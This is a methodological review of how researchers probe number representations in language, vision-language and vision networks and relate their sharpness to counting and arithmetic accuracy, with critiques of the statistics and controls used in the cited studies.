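Dai and Fan compared six open models' answers with the readings of ridge probes on the last token of the prompt. Below each model's capacity, the best probe's rounded readings were exact 69% to 96% of the time. This rate was within 7 percentage points of the answers' rate in three models and 19 to 38 points higher in the other three. At lengths up to 25% beyond capacity, the readings were exact at most 11% of the time, less often than the answers were.

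The first version of *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* reported that the linear signal in Gemma 3 27B disappeared at the length where the answers failed. The later version describes a signal that weakens beyond capacity but survives in the early layers. At the earliest layer probed, the reading rose by 0.3 to 0.5 instead of 1 for each added item in five of the six models. At the last layer, it fell as the true count rose.

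These readings come from probes trained only on lengths below capacity. If the representation curves as the count grows, a straight-line probe trained on 1 to 50 items may fail at 60 even though the count is still there. Ait Hou and colleagues also found that their probes didn't work beyond their training range. Researchers would need a probe trained on lengths both below and above capacity to conclude that the exact count is missing.

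When a prompt repeats one item, its length also increases with the count, so a probe could predict the count from position alone. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, trained probes on 13 prompts in which a word appeared 3 to 15 times. In Llama-3.2-1B, the probes had an R² above 0.99 from the first layer onward, although the model answered 8 when the word "apple" appeared ten times. Their success after a single layer makes it more likely that they used position.

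Dai and Fan separated count from length by mixing the target symbol with others. They could then decode the two separately, along nearly perpendicular directions. New probes trained on these sequences were within one of the true count 43% to 86% of the time, more often than the models' answers in four of the six models. The probes were exact only 19% to 29% of the time, which was 3 to 16 percentage points more often than the answers in three models and less often in the other three. When the count can't be inferred from length, the evidence that models represent an exact count they fail to report is much weaker than the evidence that they represent an approximate one.

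### Does the probe have an unfair advantage?

The probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples of the test task and can only output a valid count. The model gets an instruction and perhaps an example, and must choose among all the tokens in its vocabulary. A gap between them might therefore reflect the probe's extra training rather than the model's failure to output a count it has already computed.

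Khoshnoodi and Bargal reply that a linear probe on the final state has no more capacity than the language head, which is also a linear map of that state. This rules out the worry that the probe performs a more complicated calculation, but the two are still trained differently. The language head's weights have to work for every text the model might produce, while the probe's weights are fitted only to 20 counts.

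Shuffled labels don't settle the matter either, because they give the answer no training.

Ait Hou and colleagues trained another probe in the same way to predict the model's answer instead of the true count. On lists that the model got wrong, this probe was right 40% to 76% of the time, while the probe for the true count was right 85% to 96% of the time. This seems to suggest that the true count is clearer in the hidden state than the answer is. But both probes had a single numerical output, which suits a steadily rising count better than answers that jump between even numbers. Probes with separate weights for each number would make the contrast more convincing.

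A simple way to improve the model's answers is to correct them with the labels used to train the probe. In Ait Hou and colleagues' test, 99% of Llama 3.1-70B's wrong answers were too low. If a model reliably answers 10 for lists of 12, a table of corrections fitted to labelled examples would fix the error without access to the hidden states. Only the part of the gap between probe and answers that remains after this correction supports the claim that the hidden state contains more than the answer.

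In the video study, after controlling for duration, the true count correlated 0.71 with the Cosmos-Reason2 probe's readings and only 0.33 with the model's answers. Rescaling the answers would not have closed this gap, because a correlation stays the same when every answer is multiplied by a positive constant or shifted by a fixed amount.

Researchers can also fine-tune the model itself on the probe's examples. When Yuchi and colleagues did this, they closed about 34 points of the 39-percentage-point gap between the model's answers and the probes. Much of the original gap therefore depended on the model not having been trained to answer the task. But the fine-tuning may also have improved the hidden states.

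The most direct test is to train only the language head, using the same examples as the probe and leaving the hidden states unchanged. Garcia (2026) came close to this in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, using Qwen3-8B to count things mentioned in a passage, such as cats. When Garcia allowed only the digits 1 to 9 as answers, the model was right 13.7% of the time. Garcia then trained the nine rows of the language head that score those digits, which raised accuracy to 60.7%. Because nothing else in the network changed, the final hidden state must already have contained the information behind the improvement. This answers the fairness objection for a large part of the gap.

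The probe in that experiment reached 98.7%, but the remaining 38 points are harder to interpret. Garcia's probes read an average of the hidden states at the words being counted, whereas the language head reads the state at the end of the prompt. Picking out the right words is part of the counting task, and that part was already done for the probe but not for the language head.

The repair also failed when the model wrote its answer freely. Accuracy was 0%, even though the trained rows gave the right digit the highest score among all tokens 60.3% of the time. The rows may have made the model keep adding digits, which would turn a correct 5 into 55. Garcia instead attributes the failure to how earlier layers pass on the count. Training a small set of added weights in the attention layers raised accuracy in free answers from 7.2% to 83.1%.

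The opposite remedy is to use no trained probe, which avoids the fairness objection. The logit lens applies the model's own language head to the hidden state at an earlier layer, so it needs no labelled examples. Venkatesh used it on Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 14 when the word "apple" appeared ten times. The highest-scoring number was the correct 10 after layers 24 and 25 of 28, and 14 after layer 26.

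But this was one prompt, and the leading number had already changed several times in earlier layers, so 10 may have come up by chance. In Llama-3.2-1B, the leading number was 12 just before it changed to the final answer, 8. The evidence would be much stronger if the same layers gave the correct count for lists of many lengths.

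## Whether models with sharper number representations answer better

Researchers can look for a link between representations and answers within one model by checking whether the numbers it represents badly are the ones it gets wrong. They can also compare different models, as Yuchi and colleagues did with seven.

Within one model, every number passes through the same weights and readout, so differences in training or model size can't explain why the model makes more errors with 4 than with 5. But the result holds only for that model, and the numbers still differ in magnitude, digits and how often they occur in text. A comparison between models could reveal a general trend, but two models usually differ in many ways, including size, training text and tokenizer.

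### Misread numbers and wrong sums

In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues compared number representations with answers within individual models. They used Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models, which have a single token for each integer from 0 to 999. Each number therefore has only one embedding, so a probe with separate weights for each number could never identify a number missing from its training set.

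Their probe instead gives every candidate number *n* the score

(*A s<sub>n</sub>*) · (*B x*)

where *x* is the embedding, *s<sub>n</sub>* is a fixed list of sines and cosines computed from *n*, and *A* and *B* are learned. *B* reduces the embedding to 100 values, *A* turns the sines and cosines into 100 values to compare with them, and the probe outputs the number with the highest score. Since a formula supplies *s<sub>n</sub>* for every number, the probe can identify 42 without having trained on it. In 20 rounds, each holding out a different twentieth of the numbers, it was almost always right for most models. When Kadlčík and colleagues shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, its accuracy fell to zero.

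They then asked the models to add pairs of numbers from 1 to 499 and to subtract pairs from 1 to 999. For six models, they counted how many wrong answers involved an operand that the probe had misread.

| Model | Wrong additions (%) | Share with a misread operand (%) | Wrong subtractions (%) | Share with a misread operand (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 22.21 | 39.12 | 28.08 | 9.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.12 | 21.34 | 0.36 | 29.51 |
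| OLMo 2 13B | 0.21 | 41.22 | 0.17 | 26.83 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 0.05 | – | 0.37 | – |
| Llama 3 1B | 2.58 | 4.61 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.45 | 1.24 | 0.15 | 1.04 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.24 | 8.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Phi 4 15B | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | – |

Kadlčík and colleagues conclude that imprecise embeddings explain a large portion of the errors. Even taken at face value, the shares of errors with a misread operand support this only for the OLMo models, and they are hard to interpret without knowing how many correct answers also involved a misread operand. If the probe misreads a fraction *p* of the numbers, a random pair contains at least one misread number with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². With *p* = 22%, that is 39%, the same as the share for additions in OLMo 2 1B. The researchers observe that the shares tend to be higher in models where the probe works less well, but this would happen even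 if misread numbers caused no errors.

For Llama 3 1B, the paper lists the tokens that the probe misread (0, 4, 977 and 999), so the baseline share of pairs containing one can be worked out. Assuming that the error analysis used the same four, only 4 falls in the range for addition, which means the addition result rests on one number. About 0.4% of the addition pairs contain a 4, compared with 4.6% of the errors. This implies that the model got about 30% of sums with a 4 wrong and about 2.5% of the others. Subtraction shows no such link, since 0.6% of the pairs contain 4, 977 or 999 but only 0.39% of the errors do.

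This kind of comparison is difficult when embeddings are precise. If a probe reads 996 of 1,000 numbers correctly, the researcher has only four misread numbers to study, and some other peculiarity of those four could explain any difference in the model's answers.

To test whether the bad embeddings caused errors, Kadlčík and colleagues froze the probe and adjusted the four embeddings until they fitted the pattern it had learned from the others. The error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% in additions with one of the four numbers as an operand or as the correct result, and from 8.5% to 7.7% in multiplications. Both rates fell as predicted, but most of the errors remained, and the researchers call the experiment anecdotal in scale. They don't report a control that moves well-decoded embeddings by the same distance.

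### How often a number occurs in text

A number that rarely appears in the training text may have a poor embedding, and the model will also have had little practice calculating with it. The two problems would then occur together without one causing the other. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that arithmetic accuracy is correlated far more closely with the frequency of the operands in training text than with model size. Frequency is also reflected in the representations. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports that the strength of a model's linear representations carries information about its training text.

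Rarity is a poor explanation for the four misread tokens, though, since 0 and 4 are both very common.

The effect of frequency also depends on what the researcher measures. *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise* (2026) examines how much the hidden states for each of 26 numbers vary. In three models, the states varied more for numbers that occur more often, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.85. The most frequent numbers would therefore have the worst representations if variation were the only measure.

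However, the scatter has to be compared with the distance between numbers. Along the direction that carries magnitude, the scatter shrank as the number grew, in proportion to *n*<sup>−0.17</sup> in the weakest case and *n*<sup>−0.42</sup> in the strongest. From 10 to 100, it would fall to between 38% and 68% of its earlier value. On a logarithmic number line, the gap between neighboring numbers falls to about 10% of its earlier value, so neighbors near 100 would still be much harder to separate than neighbors near 10.

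Researchers can measure frequency directly when the training text is public. *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) uses three models trained on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte text collection. It counts how often each term occurs there and how often two terms occur within five words of each other, then compares those counts with accuracy on numerical questions. A researcher could use such counts to compare misread numbers with equally common well-read ones.

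### Errors that arise after the input

An accurate embedding doesn't guarantee an accurate sum, because the model still has to do the calculation. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that small neural-network probes could recover the operands at layer 5. Other probes, trained to predict whether the model's answer would be correct, were near chance in the early layers and much better in later ones. On problems solved step by step, these probes reached 80% to 90% accuracy.

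Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), who also ran the embedding study, looked for the layers where Llama 3.2 3B's calculations go wrong. In *Unravelling the Mechanisms of Manipulating Numbers in Language Models*, the first version of *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, they used the periodic probe to search the model's layers for the correct result. Among the problems the model got wrong, they found it inside the model in 56.8% of subtractions, 26.3% of multiplications and 94.4% of divisions. In more than 10% of all division cases, the probe's reading changed from the correct result to a wrong one at layer 5.

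They then removed suspect layers from the model one at a time. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.38% to 92.91%, but removing either of two other layers didn't help. In division, removing any one of the three worst layers reduced errors by 27% to 64%.

If an error counts as solved internally whenever the probe finds the correct result at any layer, the probe has many chances to be right by accident. A probe that is right by accident 5% of the time at each of 28 layers would be right at least once for 76% of the problems if the layers were independent. The layers aren't independent, so the real figure would be lower, but a baseline for accidental hits is still necessary. The baseline matters most in division, where small quotients are common and therefore easy to guess. Štefánik and colleagues also acknowledge that the lower layers held a negligible number of correct predictions,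 which limits the usefulness of deleting layers.

The deletions are better evidence than the probe counts because they improved the model's answers. The improvement suggests that some errors come from layers that disturb a calculation, however well the model represents the input numbers.

### Compression across nine language models

OLMo 2 32B got only 0.05% of additions wrong, even though its embeddings don't follow the periodic pattern and the periodic probe reads them poorly. This suggests that precise embeddings aren't what makes models good at arithmetic, but the model may represent numbers precisely in another form. If so, the probe's accuracy measures how well a model fits the probe's assumptions and is unsuitable for ranking models by sharpness.

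Štefánik and colleagues found that models with very different error rates have similar embeddings for numbers. Across the eight models they compared, the distances between embeddings were more alike for numbers than for randomly chosen tokens. The 63 most prominent frequencies were the same in all eight. The general form of the embeddings is therefore unlikely to explain why some models calculate better than others, though the embeddings could still differ in precision.

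*Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, 2026) compared nine base models, which are trained only to predict text. The researchers used PCA to estimate a scaling factor, β, for each model. Like the index of AlQuabeh and colleagues, β is smaller when the number line is more compressed. Models with less compressed lines were more accurate at comparing numbers. The researchers scored accuracy by the probability each model assigned to the possible answers, which avoids problems with how a model phrases its reply.

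They also connected compression to the training text. In four text collections they counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 and fitted

count(*N*) ∝ *N*<sup>α</sup>

where a more negative α means that large numbers are rarer. Cacioli did a similar count of about six million integers in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and found an exponent equivalent to α = −0.77. Numbers near 1,000 were therefore about a sixth as common as numbers near 100. Awad and colleagues found that models trained on text with a flatter distribution tended to have less compressed number lines.

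Awad and colleagues describe their evidence as correlational. It does not establish that seeing more large numbers gives a model a more even number line, or that a more even line improves its comparisons. The nine models were trained on four collections, which provide only four values of α. Four collections would fall into perfect order, in one direction or the other, one time in 12 by chance. The collections also differ in much besides their numbers, and the models trained on them differ in design and size.

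Theory only partly supports the link. Cacioli uses a model of efficient coding, in which a system devotes more resolution to values that occur more often. This predicts that training text will shape the number line, but also that the line will be approximately logarithmic for any exponent between −0.5 and −1.5, so modest differences between text collections in that range shouldn't matter much.

β also leaves out how much the hidden states for each number scatter, so weaker compression does not necessarily mean greater sharpness. Testing the claim about sharpness would require measuring *d′* on the same pairs that the models compare.

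### Seven vision-language models in two clusters

*Numerosity VLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven vision-language models on 10,800 pictures, each containing 1 to 100 objects. The models chose from 12 possible counts, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time. Their accuracy ranged from 15.6% to 84.0%.

Fu, Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on the models' layers. The probes could decode the number early in the part of each model that processes the image, and by the end of that part they did well on both strong and weak models. In the language layers, the strong models retained the number, while the weak ones lost it toward the output. The researchers conclude that the differences in performance are mainly associated with language processing rather than vision.

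The pictures used for probing weaken the first half of that conclusion. Their total area rose with the count, and the probes' usual input was an average over all patches of the image, so early decoding could reflect area. The loss near the output is less open to this objection, but it is less surprising, because the weak models tended to repeat a few answers regardless of the picture and the last layers prepare the answer.

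Fu, Li and colleagues tested whether models with a better internal number line also counted better. They gave each model's language component the sentence "The number is *n*" for every *n* from 1 to 100, then used PCA on the hidden states at layer 12 to place the numbers on a line. The table gives the rank correlation between the numbers and their positions, and the R² of a logarithmic fit and a straight-line fit.

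| Model | Language component | Counting accuracy (%) | Rank correlation | Logarithmic R² | Straight-line R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15.56 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| CLIP | its own text encoder | 20.39 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Vicuna-7B | 27.24 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2-7B | 71.28 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | 77.21 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
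| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3-4B | 77.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Fu, Li and colleagues describe a broadly similar trend in geometry and counting, though the two don't match perfectly for individual models. Calculated from the values in the table, the correlation between accuracy and how well the line orders the numbers is 0.78. With seven models, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.97, so the true correlation could be close to zero or nearly perfect.

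Even this interval overstates the evidence for a positive relationship, because the models form two clusters, with four scoring above 70% and three below 30%. Within each cluster, the relationship is negative. Among the three weak models, the order of the number line gets worse as accuracy rises, and among the four strong ones the correlation is −0.38. These groups are too small to establish a negative relationship, but they don't support a positive one. The overall correlation comes entirely from the difference between the clusters, which many things other than number representations could cause.

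The language component is one possible explanation. All four strong models use a Qwen model with at least 4 billion parameters, and none of the weak ones does. InternVL3-1B, which uses a much smaller Qwen model, has by far the best number line of the three weak models but the lowest accuracy of all seven.

The results also seem to conflict with those of Awad and colleagues, whose better models had less compressed number lines. Fu, Li and colleagues describe the stronger models' lines as more ordered and more compressed. Both findings can be true because the studies used different measures. R² measures how closely the positions follow a logarithmic curve, and it depends partly on order because a disordered line fits any curve badly. The tasks also differed, since one group of models compared written numbers and the other counted objects. But the two studies can't simply be combined as evidence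 that better geometry produces better answers.

### Freedom to choose the layer

The strong correlation that Yuchi and colleagues found may be due to chance, because a search over layers gives chance many opportunities to produce one. With seven unrelated models and no true relationship, a correlation beyond ±0.75 occurs 5% of the time. If the search covers 32 layers, but similarity between neighboring layers reduces these to eight independent tries, the chance of at least one such correlation is about 34%.

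Researchers also have freedom in choosing the measure. In the data from Fu, Li and colleagues, accuracy correlates at 0.74 with the R² of a logarithmic fit and at 0.89 with the R² of a straight-line fit. A researcher could have reported the larger figure to argue that models that count well have evenly spaced number lines, although the strong models' lines are clearly closer to logarithmic.

Fixing the layer before looking at the answers removes most of this problem, and Fu, Li and colleagues used one common layer for all their models. But the same layer number can fall at different stages of processing in different models. Layer 12 is the last layer of CLIP's text encoder but only a third of the way through the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. Comparing models at the same fraction of their depth would be fairer. Researchers could also choose each model's layer by how well a probe reads held-out numbers,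 as long as they don't use the models' answers to choose it.

If a researcher has already searched the layers, a permutation test can account for that search. The researcher shuffles the accuracies among the models, repeats the entire search, and records the strongest correlation. Doing this many times shows how strong the best layer's correlation tends to be when representations and answers are unrelated. The same procedure can include a search over measures.

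### Related models and better comparisons

Related models don't provide independent evidence. Two Qwen models share much of their design and probably much of their training text, so a feature that appears in both may have arisen only once. If the seven vision-language models provide only as much information as four unrelated ones, the confidence interval around the correlation of 0.78 widens to between −0.73 and nearly 1. Resampling whole model families instead of individual models can account for this dependence in the interval.

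Comparing models within a family removes some of the differences between them. In the table above, the more accurate model in each of the three pairs (InternVL3, Qwen3-VL and LLaVA) also has the better-ordered number line. This is weak evidence that models with sharper number representations answer better, since chance alone would produce the same result in all three pairs one time in eight. But the straight-line fit gets worse from Qwen3-VL-4B to Qwen3-VL-8B, and the two LLaVA models barely count as a family for this comparison because they differ in both their vision and language components.

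Size remains a problem even within a true family, because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Addition errors fell from 22.21% in OLMo 2 1B to 0.05% in OLMo 2 32B, although the 32B model's embeddings were the ones that didn't fit the periodic pattern. Adjusting for size statistically requires many more than seven or nine models. With thirty independent models, a correlation of 0.7 would have a confidence interval of about 0.45 to 0.85, which is narrow enough to be useful.

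Researchers could avoid most of these problems by training several small models that differ only in their random starting weights. If the models with larger *d′* also answered better, neither size nor training text could explain it. To test the frequency link of Awad and colleagues, researchers could change how often large numbers appear in the training text and keep everything else fixed. Comparing checkpoints of one model would take less compute and also keep the size and design fixed, although the amount of training would vary.

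## Whether sharpness and performance rise together during training

Comparing checkpoints of one network removes differences in size and design, but a network improves at almost everything as it trains. Researchers therefore have to show that sharpness and accuracy are linked more closely than they would be just because both improve with training.

### How to measure a series of checkpoints

Checkpoints should be closest together where accuracy changes fastest, which is often very early in training. Mistry, Strock and colleagues trained a network to name the number of dots in a picture (*Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, 2023). Its accuracy rose from 13.1% to 77.0% in the first epoch (one pass through all the training pictures) and reached 97.5% after five. Saving one checkpoint per epoch would miss most of that learning. Researchers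 can use a pilot run to find where accuracy rises, then set the checkpoints for the main runs in advance.

Everything apart from the network's weights should stay the same across checkpoints, including the test items, layer, token and type of probe. If the activations double in size during training, a ridge regression needs probe weights only half as large to make the same predictions. A fixed penalty on large weights would constrain the later probes less, so they might do better for that reason alone. Rescaling the activations to the same spread at each checkpoint avoids this.

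The probe needs retraining at every checkpoint because the directions that carry number can change. In Mistry and colleagues' network, more than half of the selectively tuned units at a typical epoch were tuned to a number they had not been tuned to before training and were no longer tuned to at the end. A probe trained at an early checkpoint could therefore fail at a later one even if the numbers had become easier to separate.

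The spacing of the number line can also change. In the same network, it was roughly logarithmic before the training and nearly even afterwards. A probe fitted to the logarithm of the number at every checkpoint could therefore get worse even as neighboring numbers became easier to tell apart. Measuring *d′* separately for each pair of neighbors avoids this problem.

At each checkpoint, researchers measure sharpness and record the network's answers on the same held-out items. An early checkpoint of a language model may not answer with a number, so researchers can instead compare the scores the model gives the candidate numerals. These scores may show gradual progress before any answer is right.

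Finally, they repeat the whole training run with several random seeds. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so each run is a separate attempt at learning the same thing.

### Why two rising curves aren't enough

The following numbers are invented. They describe six checkpoints of one network, with sharpness measured as *d′*.

| Checkpoint | Sharpness | Accuracy | Change in sharpness | Change in accuracy |
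|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.52 | – | – |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.56 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 0.66 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 0.70 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 0.79 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 3.4 | 0.81 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Sharpness and accuracy correlate at 0.97, but this is weak evidence of a link, because any quantity that rises fairly steadily during training would correlate with accuracy about as strongly. The checkpoint's number in the first column, for example, correlates with accuracy at 0.99.

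Comparing the changes from one checkpoint to the next removes the overall rise. If sharpness drives accuracy, intervals with large gains in one should also have large gains in the other. The changes correlate at only 0.11, and the largest gain in sharpness, 0.8, came with an accuracy gain of just 0.04.

That low correlation doesn't rule out a link. With only five changes, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.85 to 0.91. Changes between checkpoints are also noisier than the values at each checkpoint. If each accuracy came from a separate set of 1,000 items, the difference between two accuracies would have a standard error of about 0.02, as large as the last gain in the table. Using the same items at every checkpoint reduces this noise, because the network will answer many of them the same way from one checkpoint to the next. More items and more checkpoints also help, but when checkpoints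 are very close together, most of the change between them is noise.

Comparing changes doesn't remove every shared trend either. In the table, the gains in sharpness shrink steadily, as gains from training often do. Suppose the same network was also learning to name animals in photographs, and its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.52, 0.61, 0.67, 0.72 and 0.75. Those gains also shrink, and they correlate with the gains in sharpness at 0.98, although a sharper sense of number is unlikely to help the network name animals.

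This is why researchers need an unrelated skill as a control. A link between number sharpness and counting is convincing only if it is clearly stronger than the link between number sharpness and the control. In the invented data, the link to counting is much weaker than the link to the control.

Researchers can hold the amount of training fixed by comparing runs with different random seeds at the same training step. With ten runs, they can check whether those with sharper number representations also count better. The number of training steps can't explain such a correlation, but some runs may be ahead in everything, so the control skill is still useful. With only ten runs, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level.

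A network might also develop a sharp representation first and only later learn to use it for its answers. Gains in sharpness should then predict gains in accuracy at the next checkpoint. In the invented data, pairing each change in sharpness with the change in accuracy one checkpoint later raises the correlation from 0.11 to 0.73. But this leaves only four pairs, and a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 27% of the time. Trying several lags and reporting the best one makes a false positive even more likely. A safer method is to choose the lag using some of the seeds and test it on the others.

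### A correlation over ten epochs

Mistry and colleagues did relate representation to performance from epoch to epoch, and their network produced its own answers. Its four layers, V1, V2, V3 and IPS, are named after areas of the brain's visual pathway. After the network had learned to recognize objects in photographs, they trained it on 36,000 pictures of 1 to 9 dots. Dot size, total dot area and the area of the whole group varied in eight combinations, so none of them consistently correlated with number.

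To measure tuning, Mistry and colleagues grouped the selective units by preferred number, averaged the responses in each group and fitted a bell curve to each average. In the last layer, the standard deviation of these curves fell from 9.1 to 2.47. A curve with a standard deviation of 9.1 is almost flat over the numbers 1 to 9. Precision is one divided by the square of the standard deviation, so narrower curves have higher precision.

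Over the first ten epochs, accuracy correlated with the last layer's tuning precision (0.83) and with the average distance between numbers in a two-dimensional map of that layer's activity (0.81).

Both are correlations between levels, so shared trends could produce them. The reported p-value for the first, 0.0027, is what ten independent observations would give, but the epochs are not independent because each starts with the previous one's weights. The first observation also comes after most of the learning, since accuracy rose by about 64 percentage points in the first epoch and by only 22 in the next nine.

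The earlier layers are a poor control for whether the last layer's measures correlated with accuracy only because both changed over training. None of the earlier layers' measures correlated with accuracy, but their tuning changed much less than the last layer's, and a measure with little trend of its own can't share a trend with accuracy. A better control would be some other property that the last layer came to represent more sharply over the same ten epochs.

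Mistry and colleagues also tracked the units that were tuned to number before the dot training. In the last layer, 2.9% of these units kept their preferred number, 17% switched to a different number, and 80% no longer passed the test for selectivity. The sharper tuning at later checkpoints therefore belonged mostly to different units. A researcher who followed only the original units would have concluded that the network was losing its number representation as it learned to answer.

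To test whether the original units still mattered, Mistry and colleagues disconnected parts of the last layer from the output. The network was still 99.7% accurate without the units that had kept their preferred number, but accuracy fell to 25% when only those units were connected, compared with 11% for guessing. They conclude that number units produced by general visual experience are not an essential foundation for learning numbers.

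The ablations are weaker evidence for that conclusion than they appear. Under the stricter definition of selectivity, only about 0.2% of the layer's units kept their preference. Removing so few units from almost any large layer would probably do little, and keeping only that many would usually do a lot of damage. Neither ablation was compared with the same ablation on a random set of units of equal size, which would show whether the original units mattered less than others. There is much stronger evidence that units retuned than that the early units were unnecessary, since the early units might also have helped the network learn before they changed.

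### Sharper choices from a less orderly representation

Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, compared an early and a late stage of training in 144 networks with different designs and starting weights. The networks learned the statistical structure of dot pictures without receiving any counts. The researchers added a linear classifier after 1 epoch ("young" networks) and again after 200 ("mature" networks). The classifier learned to choose which of two pictures had more dots.

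The Weber fraction, estimated from the classifier's choices, fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Testolin and colleagues compare this drop with the improvement during childhood.

They also compared the networks' internal activity with number directly. For every pair of pictures, they measured the difference between the two patterns of activity and the difference between the two numbers, then calculated the rank correlation between these measures. In the best-performing network design, this correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.33 as the network matured. By that measure, the representation came to match number less well, although the choices based on it became more precise.

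The apparent contradiction comes from the internal measure, which uses the whole pattern of activity. If a network starts to represent dot size more strongly, two pictures with the same number of dots but different dot sizes will produce less similar patterns, and the match with number will fall. A linear classifier can ignore the directions that carry size, so its choices need not get worse. Testolin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that training had separated the different properties of the pictures. In the young network, activity matched the area of the whole group (0.69) better than it matched number. In the mature network, activity matched number and the dots' total perimeter best, both at 0.33, just ahead of the area of the group at 0.30.

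A researcher who used this measure to gauge sharpness would have reported that, between sharpness and performance, one rose as the other fell. Measuring *d′* along the classifier's own direction would be a fairer test.

Training also changed which property of the pictures most influenced the networks' choices. Testolin and colleagues represented this influence as a direction in a space of picture properties, where a smaller angle means a closer match. In the young networks, the direction was closer to the total perimeter of the dots (11.7°) than to their number (15.6°). In the mature networks, it was 4.5° from number and 16.0° from perimeter. Some of the networks' improvement may therefore come from judging the right property rather than from judging number more finely.

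The experiment had 144 networks at the same two stages of training, so it could in principle have compared networks with equal training. But the analysis of internal activity covered only the best design, and the networks behaved so similarly that there was little variation in performance to explain.

### Trained and untrained AlexNet

Cho and colleagues found a small gain in accuracy when they trained AlexNet on photographs, but that gain depends heavily on which measure of performance they used. The table adds several of their other results. All the accuracies again come from fitted linear readouts.

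| Measure | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity index of number-tuned units | 0.569 | 0.948 |
| Share of units tuned to number | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Average overlap between two numbers | 0.547 | 0.242 |
| Angle between number and proportion | 5.8° | 31.6° |
| Choosing the larger number, from 256 selective units | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| Choosing the larger number, from the whole layer | 93.2% | 95.8% |
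| Choosing the larger number, one dot apart, with the proportion of white dots favoring the other picture | 58.4% | 68.1% |
| Choosing the higher proportion of white dots, with the count of white dots favoring the other picture | 49.9% | 60.6% |

The gain of 0.9 percentage points was measured on a fairly easy task, using only selected units. When the numbers differed by one dot and the proportion was misleading, training raised accuracy by nearly ten points. On easy pairs, sharpness can improve without raising accuracy. In an extreme case, Cho and colleagues trained a network based on DenseNet121, another image-classification design. Training reduced the average overlap between numbers from 0.734 to 0.306, but accuracy at choosing the larger number, already near its maximum, slipped from 97.4% to 96.8%.

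The most striking improvement in performance, from 49.9% to 60.6%, was on a judgment of proportion in which the count interferes. It is better evidence that training separated proportion from count than that it sharpened the representation of number.

Accuracy on misleading pairs alone can also be deceptive. A version of AlexNet trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% on the misleading proportion pairs, compared with 60.6% for the version trained on photographs. But when count and proportion agreed, the noise-trained version scored 52.3% and the other scored 78.9%. A readout that tends to choose the picture with fewer white dots will score well on pairs where that picture is the correct answer. Researchers should therefore track accuracy on both kinds of pair across checkpoints.

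### Editing the angle and the overlap

Comparing trained with untrained networks can't separate the effect of angle from that of overlap, because training changed both. Cho and colleagues therefore edited the activity of 12 trained networks without changing the pictures or the weights.

To change the overlap, they moved each picture's activity *x* toward or away from the average *μ<sub>c</sub>* of all pictures with the same number and proportion:

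*x*′ = *x* + (*a* − 1)·*QQ*<sup>T</sup>(*x* − *μ<sub>c</sub>*)

The columns of *Q* are the directions that carry number and proportion, so *QQ*<sup>T</sup> restricts the edit to those directions. Setting *a* to 2 doubles the spread around each average without moving the averages. Along these directions, a *d′* of 2 between two numbers would fall to 1, and the best cutoff would sort 69% of single pictures correctly instead of 84%. Cho and colleagues used values of *a* from 0.25 to 4 and fitted new readouts for each value. The readouts became less accurate as the overlap increased.

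This result was close to inevitable, because blurring the main directions for number will normally hurt any readout that uses them, although the readouts could still use directions that were not edited. The edit also used the correct labels of the test pictures to find each average, so it is a test of the representation and not a method for improving a network.

The angle had a different effect. When Cho and colleagues changed it by up to 15° in either direction while keeping the overlap nearly constant, decoding accuracy hardly changed. But larger angles led to less damage when they deleted the directions for proportion and reused the same readout for number.

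Deleting the proportion directions removes more of the number signal in untrained AlexNet than in the trained version because the number direction lies closer to them. If the angle between them is *θ*, a share sin *θ* of the signal is left. That would be about 10% in the untrained network, where the angle is 5.8°, and 52% in the trained one, where it is 31.6°. Consistent with this, the deletion increased the average error in reading number, measured before any editing, by 3.22 dots in the untrained network and 1.97 in the trained one.

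Together, the edits separate two changes that a single accuracy figure combines. During training, number can become easier to decode because the representations of different values overlap less. It can also become more independent of other quantities because the angle between their directions grows. A study of training checkpoints that records only decoding accuracy would probably miss the second change.

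### The same number of epochs, different training

Cho and colleagues also trained AlexNet in several other ways, eight of them for the same 90 epochs. They trained some versions on photographs, others on artificial patterns, and one on photographs with shuffled category labels. Comparing these eight versions holds the number of epochs fixed, as comparing seeds would.

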